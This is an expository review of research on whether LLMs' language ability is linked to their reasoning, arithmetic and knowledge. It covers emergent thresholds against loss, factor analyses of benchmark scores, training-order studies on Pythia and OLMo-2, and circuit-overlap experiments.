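Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

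The correlation between loss and score was −0.994 for the general-knowledge test TriviaQA and −0.874 for the English GSM8K. The GSM8K correlation is weaker partly because scores stayed flat until loss reached the threshold. In a separate experiment, 28 smaller models trained on up to 500 billion tokens never scored clearly above chance on the four harder tests.

Du and colleagues then tested whether scoring that gives partial credit would remove the threshold on the two exam collections. The threshold remained when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but never beyond 0.75, which a model can get on four-option questions by giving every option 25%. A model that always puts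 all its probability on option A averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread, so the score can halve without the model getting any better at picking the right answer.

This is a good reply to part of the metric argument, because Schaeffer and colleagues had also relied on the Brier score, in their case for LaMDA. But Du and colleagues reported this check only for exam questions, not for the mathematics problems, which are closer to a non-language skill. None of their 12 tests used symbols alone. A model has to read a word problem before it can solve it, so a threshold on GSM8K could come from the reading, the arithmetic or the need to get several steps right in a row.

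A threshold in the overall loss is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which learning to add barely changed the average, if the loss tracks a model's general progress. When many models train on the same text, they tend to learn the same things in roughly the same order, so the loss indicates how far each has progressed. Researchers can then predict from a loss of 2.2 that a model is about to improve at exam questions, just as they could roughly estimate a child's vocabulary from the child's height. Lowering the loss in some other way, such as by predicting punctuation better, would not necessarily improve the exam score.

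Du and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned a pattern such as addition while it still predicts the rest of its training text poorly. They compare the thresholds with grokking, in which a network goes from guessing to near-perfect answers long after memorising its training examples. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar explanation, in which circuits that memorise compete with circuits that generalise.

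If overall loss tracks when a model gains skills, the loss at which a given skill appears should depend on the training text. Du and colleagues warn that loss values from different bodies of text are not comparable. A 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, cited in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), supports them. It found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stay the same.

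### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers have not settled on either account. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats sudden emergence as contested, and *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It also cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, which leaves many tasks whose scores do not follow a simple curve.

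*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measured how well each model predicted the correct response, rather than how often it answered correctly, on tests where its small and medium models were close to guessing. These included GSM8K and a programming test. Runs of different sizes, with different ways of stretching the training data, fell on a single curve when this measure was plotted against the overall loss. So models may make progress on a test well before they start passing it. On GSM8K, though, some of that progress may be linguistic, because a written solution to a word problem contains a good deal of ordinary English, which a model can learn to predict without getting better at the mathematics.

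*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes methods that use loss on one body of text to predict loss on another, for models trained with up to about 20 times as much computation. These forecasts work better than forecasts of test scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that predicting task performance has proved much noisier than predicting loss, and that post-training can shift task scores substantially without any change in pretraining.

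The link between text prediction and other skills also weakens when developers train a model further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that pulls parameters towards zero, and then fine-tuned the resulting models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better afterwards. But some models with nearly the same loss ended up with different scores, and in some cases the model with the lower loss did worse. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well but differ in how readily they learn to reason, which suggests that pretraining loss doesn't capture everything that matters for later skills.

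### Compression and benchmark scores

Comparing models from different companies requires a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and compression provides one. If a model assigns a token probability *p*, a program can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, so a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Dividing the total bits by the number of characters gives bits per character, which can be compared across models with different vocabularies. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token, at four characters per token, is about 0.72 bits per character.

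In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared models' bits per character with their scores in three areas, including general knowledge and coding. The relationship was nearly linear. The correlation was −0.951 for TriviaQA, −0.890 for MMLU, −0.881 for HellaSwag (a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scene), and between −0.9 and −1 for each coding test. The correlations are negative because better models need fewer bits per character.

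Bits per character mix language and knowledge, just as the loss does, so this correlation doesn't show that good language use brings other abilities with it. Imagine a text in which half the tokens depend on grammar and half on facts. One model has a loss of 1.0 on the grammar tokens and 3.0 on the fact tokens, and another has 1.2 and 2.8. Both average 2.0, so they compress the text equally well, but the first should do better on a grammar test and the second on a general-knowledge test. In practice, large models trained on more text usually improve at both, so we can't tell from a correlation across models which improvement raised the score.

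Knowledge may contribute to the link between compression and MMLU scores. Huang and colleagues first measured compression on ordinary web pages, which don't closely resemble MMLU's exam questions. When they used textbooks instead, the correlation strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930, raising the variation explained from about 79% to 86%. If general command of English accounted for the whole relationship, switching to textbooks should have made little difference. But the change is modest, and textbooks differ from web pages in style as well as content.

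Code raises a similar problem. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes earlier research for mostly treating code as a branch of natural language, even though code has strict grammar and expresses abstractions through formal devices such as functions and classes. Compressing code well shows that a model has learned something about code, but not whether its knowledge of English helped.

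### Grammar levels off early

The average hides what a model is learning, so researchers have tested separate skills at different amounts of training. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa, an older kind of model that learns by filling in hidden words, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words. The researchers applied probes like those in the chess experiments, tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences, and fine-tuned them on tasks that require understanding a text.

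The models needed between 10 million and 100 million words of training text to encode most of the features of syntax and meaning that the researchers tested. They needed far more to learn the common-sense knowledge and other skills that typical language-understanding tasks require, so they still had much room to improve on those tasks when their learning of language features levelled off.

Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) also used RoBERTa in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* They found that models trained on more text encoded more syntactic information but did not always perform better across different grammatical constructions.

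In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed individual models through training instead of comparing finished ones. They used Pythia, a family of open models, and tested 34 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model, from the untrained network to about 300 billion tokens. Two sets of sentence tests, including BLiMP, measured grammar. Six other tests covered science questions, common sense, and physical and social reasoning. On every test, the model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability.

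Formal competence levelled off at around 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the way through training. Scores for knowledge and reasoning started to rise later and were still rising after that point. AlKhamissi and colleagues excluded the three smallest models from this comparison because they scored no better than chance on many of the knowledge and reasoning tests. They also found that networks with random parameters scored above chance on grammar, so a small part of the grammar score doesn't come from training.

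All of these knowledge and reasoning tests use sentences. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) added two tests that don't. They wanted to explain why, as training goes on, a model's internal activations become better at predicting activity in the left half of a listener's brain than in the right. To find out which ability developed alongside this change, they tested ten checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, saved after between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training.

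Their arithmetic test consists of pairs such as "36 × 41 = 1476" and "36 × 41 = 1486", and the model scores a point when it gives the true equation a higher probability. A bracket test works the same way, pairing a string of 32 correctly matched brackets with a copy in which two neighbouring brackets are swapped. BLiMP also compares the probabilities of two nearly identical strings, so the researchers could compare grammar, arithmetic and bracket matching using the same kind of scoring.

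OLMo-2's grammar improved most rapidly at around 10 billion tokens, about a quarter of 1% of the text it had seen by the last checkpoint. The model also started to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. It had learned to match brackets much earlier, and its arithmetic followed a different curve from grammar. Scores on GSM8K and on tests of knowledge and common sense kept improving after the main rise in grammar. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier also found the mismatch between grammar and the bracket and arithmetic tests in two Pythia models. Their figure of 10 billion tokens for OLMo-2 is higher than the 4 billion at which AlKhamissi and colleagues saw grammar level off, but both are very early in training.

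### What the order of learning can show

Pythia's scores on science questions kept rising for most of the training that remained after its grammar levelled off, so something other than the measured grammar must have been improving. In the bracket test, the model could tell matched brackets from mismatched ones before it had learned much grammar, so that skill can't have depended on good grammar.

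However, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that the model may have achieved the bracket result by using attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the prompt, or by noticing brackets that cannot be neighbours, such as an opening curly bracket followed directly by a closing round one. Either method would succeed on many of the pairs without any general ability to keep track of nested brackets.

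A skill that appears after grammar may still depend on it. A child who learns to read at six probably needs that skill to study history at twelve. A model might likewise need to parse sentences before it can learn from a textbook, and keep learning facts long after its parsing has stopped improving. The learning curves would look much the same if the two skills had developed independently.

Timing also depends on how often a skill comes up in the training text. OLMo-2 trained mostly on English, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier found that its French and Chinese grammar developed later and more slowly than its English grammar. French grammar is still a language ability, so a difference in timing doesn't show that a skill is separate from language. Addition might develop at a different time because sums are rarer than sentences, not because the network learns them in a different way.

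Test difficulty can also create a gap. A model that scores near the maximum on BLiMP may still be improving on rare constructions that the test doesn't include, so a flat score doesn't prove that the model has stopped learning grammar. GSM8K is harder because the final answer has to be exactly right, often after several steps. As in the five-digit table, GSM8K scores would rise late even if accuracy on each step had been improving from the start.

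The comparison between arithmetic and grammar in OLMo-2 avoids this last problem, since both tests measure only which of two strings the model gives a higher probability. So it is better evidence of partial independence than the late rise in GSM8K scores. But sums are still less common in the training text than the grammatical patterns tested. To remove that difference, researchers would have to train a model on text in which both were equally common.

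## Whether models that are better at language are better at everything else

Researchers can compare hundreds of finished models using published scores on the same tests. If grammar and arithmetic depend on each other, models with better grammar should tend to be better at arithmetic too. Scores on most tests do rise together across models, but it is much harder to tell why.

### Summarising a table of scores

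These comparisons start from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The correlation between two columns is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A table of 27 tests has 351 pairs of columns, so researchers look for a shorter description of the correlations.

Factor analysis assumes that scores on many tests come from a few underlying abilities, called factors. For a single model, it says

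*x* = Λ*f* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of the model's test scores and *f* is the list of its levels on the factors. Λ (capital lambda) is a table of loadings, which are how strongly each test responds to each factor. *e* is the part of each score specific to that test, such as the effect of an odd answer format. Suppose an arithmetic test loads 0.9 on reasoning and 0.1 on language. A model that is one standard deviation above average in reasoning and two below in language should score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 standard deviations above average, give or take *e*. Researchers know only the scores, so they use software to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests.

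Principal component analysis is simpler. It finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The method has no error term, so the quirks of individual tests end up in the components, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis.

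Researchers usually report the share of the variance in scores that the largest component accounts for. If there are *k* tests and every pair correlates at *r*, that share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For five tests, it is 20% if the scores are unrelated, 60% if every pair correlates at 0.5, and 90% if every pair correlates at 0.875. A large share therefore mostly means that the tests correlate, and it doesn't explain why they do.

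The number and meaning of the factors also depend partly on the researcher's choices. Multiplying the loadings by a suitable matrix *R*, and the factors by its inverse, leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because (Λ*R*)(*R*⁻¹*f*) = Λ*f*. The same scores can therefore fit either one broad ability with some narrower ones or several overlapping abilities.

### One general factor or several

Burnell and colleagues' 2023 analysis bears most directly on the question, because it included a grammar test. Burnell and colleagues took the scores of 29 models, with between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variance, and the researchers interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The loadings for some of the tasks were:

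| Task | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (XSUM) | 0.91 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Predicting the text of tweets (TwitterAAE) | −0.09 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Preferring the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Pattern matching, posed in English | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Pattern matching, posed in abstract symbols | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
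| Bracket matching (Dyck) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

Grammar and mathematics appeared only weakly related. The language-modelling and reasoning factors correlated at 0.22 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.53), so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

The factor model also fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.70, and Kearns notes that social scientists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected this with so few language models, and a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, put the same four tests in the language-modelling group. The separate language factor may partly reflect how the tests were scored, since all four use the probabilities that a language model gives to text, whereas GSM8K requires it to produce an answer.

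Other researchers have found one dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard. They first tried to fit separate factors modelled on human abilities, including quantitative knowledge and reading and writing, but could not get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Every test loaded heavily on the general factor, with an average loading of 0.81.

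*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the test scores of 77 base models from 21 families (the different sizes of LLaMA-2, for example, form one family). The first component was a weighted average of all the tests and accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together the three accounted for about 97%.

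*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead extracted eight factors, including general language understanding and a combination of truthfulness and instruction following. It used varimax, a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated. If the models have a general ability, varimax will tend to spread it across the eight factors rather than show it as a single factor.

These results conflict less than the number of factors suggests. Burnell and colleagues' three factors all correlate positively, so a broader ability could contribute to each of them. The choice of tests matters more. Ruan and colleagues tested general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability, but they didn't measure grammar separately from the content of the sentences. Their large first component shows that models with more knowledge also tend to be better at mathematics and code,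 but it provides very little evidence about whether better grammar goes with any of these.

### Newer models

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) repeated the exercise with 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of the paper's main tests: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with 40–60% typically for human intelligence tests.

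Krakauer then divided the models by release date and used four of the tests. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He links this fall to the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. If he is right, training for reasoning has started to separate skills that used to improve together.

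Four models are too few to show this, and Krakauer says the result needs more data. Four models can produce at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variance even if the skills are unrelated. Models were also close to the maximum score on some of the tests by then. If every leading model scores about 90% on MMLU, the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which weakens the correlation with other tests.

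In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) again found a general factor, this time in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They also gave ten recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models had to complete grids of symbols, find tokens hidden in numbered boxes, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning. The text versions of these tests contain little prose beyond the English instructions. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on the standard benchmarks, but they conclude that the new tests also measure something distinct.

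This is some evidence that the general factor is more than skill at reading long questions. But there are only ten models, and they differ in size, age and developer, any of which could raise or lower all the scores together.

### Holding scale fixed

Scale is the most obvious common cause, since larger models trained on more text usually improve at both grammar and arithmetic. A partial correlation estimates how strongly two skills would correlate among models of the same scale. For skills A and B and scale S, it is

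*r*(AB, with S fixed) = (*r*AB − *r*AS × *r*BS) / √((1 − *r*AS²)(1 − *r*BS²))

Suppose that grammar and arithmetic correlate at 0.80 across a set of models, and that they correlate with scale at 0.90 and 0.85.

1. If scale were the only connection between the two skills, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.
2. That leaves 0.80 − 0.765 = 0.035 for scale to account for in some other way, or for something else to explain.
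3. Scale already predicts most of the variation in both skills, so we compare this remainder with the variation that is left: √(0.19 × 0.2775) = 0.230.
4. The partial correlation is 0.035 / 0.230, or about 0.15.

Among models of equal scale, grammar would therefore predict only about 2% of the variation in arithmetic, despite the original correlation of 0.80. This result is very sensitive to error. If the original correlation were 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.37, and grammar would predict about 14% of the variation.

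Grammar could help with arithmetic even if the partial correlation is low. In this example, scale predicts 81% of the variation in grammar, so few models have unusually good or bad grammar for their scale, and only those models could reveal an effect. The figures do rule out the possibility that scale improves arithmetic only by improving grammar, because scale and arithmetic would then correlate at about 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, not 0.85.

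Burnell and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for real models. Their language-modelling and reasoning factors correlated with the logarithm of model size at 0.49 and 0.51. The two factors correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.22, and holding size fixed reduces this to −0.04, which suggests that size explains the whole relationship.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions, complicates this. In the same data, it correlated at 0.44 with reasoning but at −0.50 with language modelling, because tuned models tended to be worse at predicting ordinary text. Holding instruction tuning fixed, but not size, raises the correlation between the two factors to 0.57. Holding both fixed gives about 0.36 if size and instruction tuning are unrelated, which is roughly true of these models. With 29 models, none of these estimates is precise, but the link between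 language and reasoning can seem absent or fairly strong depending on what a researcher adjusts for.

### A larger test of the scale explanation

Kearns used far more data, from 4,395 open models on a public leaderboard. The models had scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then fitted a curve to predict each task score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so parameter count accounted for some of the original correlation but not most of it.

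But parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on about 1 trillion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion. Kearns's adjustment treats these models as almost the same size, so if the extra text improves every skill, their adjusted scores will still rise together. Ruan and colleagues used training computation, which depends on both parameters and text. Within each model family, it predicted more than 90% of the variation in their general component. The remaining 0.48 in Kearns's data could therefore come largely from differences in training that parameter count doesn't capture.

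Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. An ordinary factor analysis of his data produced a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. He then added parameter count to the analysis and used a logistic transformation, which allows for the way scores flatten out near guessing level and near 100%. With these changes, three substantial factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

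But Kearns also tried the transformation without adding parameter count and got almost the same result: 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation alone broke up the dominant factor, which suggests that a general factor can look stronger or weaker depending on how the analysis treats low and high scores. The breakup therefore isn't evidence that the factor was really model size.

Kearns's prediction test is also evidence that parameter count is not the full explanation. For each task, he predicted the scores of the best-performing models using either their parameter counts or their results on the other 18 tasks. The average squared error was 3.56 with parameter count alone, compared with 1.16 for his own method and 1.47 for principal components, both of which used the other tasks. A model's other scores therefore contain a good deal of information that its size does not. That information may partly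 reflect real abilities and partly reflect the quality of the model's training data or its skill at multiple-choice questions.

### Shared training data and related models

Most developers train on overlapping collections of web text. If one company filters its collection better than another, its model may be better at grammar, facts and arithmetic at once, even if it is no larger. Test questions can also leak onto the web and into the training data. A model that has memorised answers to several benchmarks will look generally capable, and larger models can usually memorise more.

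Training data can also improve some skills more than others. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, some models did especially well on the language-understanding factor after being fine-tuned on many short classification tasks. The study concludes that extra parameters added little on seven of its eight factors, and that models scored high when their design and training suited the test. This conflicts with the idea that scale improves all skills together, but the study compared models with very different designs, which can hide the effect of size within each model family.

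Many of the models in these studies are also closely related. Of Burnell and colleagues' 29 models, nine were versions of GPT-3 or InstructGPT and eight came from Cohere. If Cohere's training data were strong in English and weak in mathematics, that one choice of data would affect eight of the 29 results. Public leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone can fine-tune an open model and submit the result. Ilić and Gignac removed similar entries and cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591. Kearns kept nearly all of his, so his 4,395 models provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

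### How the tests affect the correlation

In *FAC2E*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure language and cognition separately in 15 models. Their language tests included BLiMP and questions about word meaning. Their tests of what they call world modelling covered factual knowledge, common sense and understanding of longer texts. They report relatively weak correlations between linguistic and cognitive skills, and take this as support for treating the two separately.

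However, in the average scores they publish for each of the 15 models, linguistic knowledge and world modelling correlate at about 0.91. Averaging several tests reduces noise, so averages can correlate more strongly than individual skills do, but a correlation this high is hard to reconcile with a clear separation between the two.

Wang and colleagues' results aren't good evidence of a link either, because every test was a question the model had to answer. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on example instructions and answers, scored 68 on linguistic knowledge and 49 on world modelling, compared with 54 and 30 for the original LLaMA. The fine-tuning probably raised both scores by teaching the model how to answer questions rather than much new grammar, since LLaMA had already trained on about a trillion tokens of text. In Burnell and colleagues' data, where the language tests used probabilities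 instead of answers, instruction-tuned models did worse on language.

*Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (Momentè, Suglia and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Waldis and colleagues that avoids question answering. They trained probes to read linguistic information from models' internal activations, and found that knowledge of word forms correlated highly with scores on reasoning tasks. This is evidence for some connection between formal competence and reasoning, but the correlation is across models, and differences in scale could explain it.

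Ceiling effects, by contrast, lower the observed correlation. Modern models learn most of the grammar that BLiMP tests very early in training, so their final scores differ little. If *q* is the share of the variation in a test's scores that reflects real differences rather than noise, the observed correlation between two tests is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(*q*₁*q*₂). Suppose the true correlation between grammar and arithmetic is 0.80. If 90% of the variation in arithmetic scores but only 30% of the variation in grammar scores is real, the observed correlation will be about 0.42. Researchers need harder grammar tests, with rare constructions or less common languages, before they can treat a low correlation among the best models as evidence of independence.

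Tests of other skills often contain a lot of language, as GSM8K's word problems do, and this could make their scores correlate with language ability. Burnell and colleagues' pattern-matching task helps check this because it came in two versions, one in English and one in abstract symbols. If reading ability were driving the scores, the English version should load more heavily on the language-modelling factor. It loaded less, at 0.02 compared with 0.26 for the symbols. Bracket matching, which uses no sentences, loaded more on language modelling than on reasoning. With 29 models these differences could be chance, but they give no sign that English wording connected the reasoning tasks with language.

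### Benchmarks and games

Question-and-answer benchmarks also cover a narrow range of what models do. Momentè and colleagues compared two of them, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, with a set of interactive language games such as Taboo and Wordle. They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and looked at which cognitive tests ranked the models in an order similar to that of the benchmarks or the games. They measured similarity with Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of models that two tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs (28 for eight models).

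Causal and logical reasoning correlated with both the benchmarks and the games. Working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with the games, while planning correlated more closely with the benchmarks. Size also mattered differently for the benchmarks and the games. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) scored about the same on the benchmarks but very differently on several games.

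A general factor extracted from benchmarks alone may therefore leave out skills that vary more independently. The evidence for any particular skill is weak, because with only eight models, moving one model a few ranks can noticeably change a correlation. A significant result for games and a non-significant one for benchmarks don't show that the two correlations differ. And since all the games are played in words, the study can't show whether skills outside language follow the same pattern.

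### Nearly independent skills inside one model

*larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nost, 2021) offered an early alternative to the general factor. After running a bot on several GPT models and reading tens of thousands of their outputs, the blogger nostalgebraist no longer thought of a model as having a stable set of skills. A model would get a fact right, then wrong, then right again. Its successes and failures at imitating different kinds of writer seemed "nearly independent of one another, the products of barely-coupled subsystems". When publishing the draft, nostalgebraist added that they no longer fully endorsed some of its claims.

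The independence claim is about how skills vary within one model, from one output to the next. Test scores show that skills don't vary independently from one model to another. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56 in Burnell and colleagues' data and 0.64 in Kearns's. In fact, nost also expected larger models to be better at everything, reasoning that training puts extra capacity into whatever a model predicts worst.

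Average test scores can't show whether a model's errors in language are linked to its errors in other skills. Suppose a weak model gets 30% of sums and 30% of grammar questions right, and a strong one gets 90% of each. The two skills correlate perfectly across the models. But if the strong model's errors are independent, then when given one question of each kind, it will get both right 81% of the time, and it will be no more likely to get the grammar wrong when it gets the sum wrong.

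A general factor can even arise from many separate skills. Krakauer mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 theory that mental tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Suppose models have many independent minor skills, all equally important, and each test uses a random 80% of them. Any two tests will then correlate at about 0.8 across models, although no single general ability exists. If each test uses a random half of the skills, the correlation will be about 0.5.

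Some evidence suggests that a single model's performance is as unstable as nost described. In a reply to the post, another writer, janus, reported that GPT-3 correctly sorted lists of five integers 28% of the time when given a plain description of the task, and 76% of the time when the prompt looked like Python documentation. More recent models can also be inconsistent. Haznitrama and colleagues ran the easier image version of their hidden-token test three times under identical conditions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored an average of 0.41 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

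Unstable skills may still be related. A model might lose track of the task and then fail at everything in that run, which would make its errors strongly correlated. To test nost's idea, researchers would have to give one model many mixed sets of language and non-language problems and check whether it fails at both kinds in the same runs.

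## Whether language and other skills use the same circuits

Researchers test whether two skills use the same parts of a model by comparing the circuits for two tasks. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. This method changes the network's internal signals and measures the effect on the model's answers, whereas the board-state probes in the chess experiments only read those signals.

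### How researchers find a circuit

The components are the model's attention heads and feed-forward networks. Each one adds its output to a running list of numbers that all later components take as input, so each component is connected to every later one. Even a small model has tens of thousands of these connections.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, used a typical procedure:

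1. Write pairs of inputs that differ in one detail that changes the answer. For verb agreement, the clean input "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and the corrupted input "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is".
2. Choose a score, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular verbs.
3. Run the model on both inputs and save the signals that the components send.
4. For each connection, estimate how much the score would change if that connection carried its corrupted signal and the rest stayed clean.
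5. Keep the connections with the largest estimated effects.
6. Run the model on the clean input with corrupted signals on every connection outside the circuit, and check that the score stays close to the original.

Measuring each effect in step 4 directly would take a separate run for every connection. The researchers estimate it instead:

effect ≈ (*z*′ − *z*) · ∇*m*

Here *z* is the clean signal, *z*′ is the corrupted one, and ∇*m* is how steeply the score *m* changes with the input to the receiving component. If the signal changes by 2 units and each unit lowers the score by 0.05, the estimated effect is −0.1. Estimating the effects of all the connections takes only two runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes the slopes. These estimates are often inaccurate, so Hanna and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the slope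 over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs.

The check in step 6 gives a number, the circuit's faithfulness:

*F* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(corrupted)) / (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted))

Suppose the full model scores 0.8 on the clean input and −0.7 on the corrupted one, and the circuit scores 0.6. The circuit's faithfulness is (0.6 + 0.7)/(0.8 + 0.7), or 0.87. For each task, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out connections that make the right answer less likely.

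### Two ways to compare circuits

The simplest way to compare two circuits is by their overlap, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Overlap ranges from 0 for circuits that share no connections to 1 for identical circuits.

Suppose a network has 100,000 connections and two circuits contain 2,000 each. Their overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that are in at least one of them. If each circuit's connections were chosen at random, the two would share about 2% of 2,000, or 40, and their overlap would be 40/3,960, or 0.01. If they share 520, their overlap is 520/3,480, or 0.15. That is far above chance, but 74% of each circuit's connections are not in the other.

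Differences in circuit size also limit overlap. Hanna and colleagues found that the average verb-agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's connections, while the average circuit for a task about the colours of objects contained 3.00%. Even if a circuit of the larger size contained all of one of the smaller size, their overlap would be only 0.24.

Overlap counts all connections equally, although a few may have most of the effect on the model's output. Cross-task faithfulness allows for this by measuring how well one task's circuit performs another task. To test a grammar circuit on arithmetic, researchers run the model on a sum and keep the original signals only on the connections in the grammar circuit. They replace the signals on all other connections with those from a different sum, then calculate *F* as before. A value near 0 means that the grammar circuit carries almost none of the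 information the model needs to tell the two sums apart.

### Grammar and reasoning in five models

Hanna and colleagues asked whether language models contain anything like the human language network, a set of brain regions that, on one influential account, responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to mathematics or reasoning. They studied versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2, Mistral and OLMo with 2 to 8 billion parameters, about the largest models their method could handle. They used 500 examples to find each circuit.

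Five tasks tested formal competence. The models had to make verbs agree with their subjects, choose "he" or "she", choose "never" or "ever", name the category that roses belong to, and form plurals of invented words such as "trult". The other five tested functional competence: identifying who received an object, tracking which box held what, recalling an object's colour, giving a year later than a stated one, and naming capital cities.

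Pairs of formal tasks had circuits with a median overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs. If the two circuits were equal in size, an overlap of 0.15 would mean they shared about a quarter of their connections, and 0.11 about a fifth. Nearly all pairs overlapped much more than random circuits would. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which are almost the same task.

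The functional tasks were in English, so their circuits might have overlapped with grammar circuits simply because the model had to read the question. Hanna and colleagues tested this with two tasks that contain no sentences. One used sums such as "25 + 3 =", and in the other the model had to repeat the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average. The arithmetic circuit didn't overlap especially strongly with the circuit for choosing a later year, although both tasks involve numbers. The researchers studied sums only in Llama 3, because models split numbers into tokens in different ways.

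Most of the shared connections ran between feed-forward networks. Every circuit included all of the model's feed-forward networks, which Hanna and colleagues call an "MLP backbone" (MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward network). Removing the connections common to all the tasks cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. Many pairs of tasks therefore share some connections that not every task uses.

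Cross-task faithfulness separated the two groups better. Formal circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits had a median of 0.14 on other functional tasks. When tested on tasks from the other group, the circuits had medians of 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks clustered together. The division became clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

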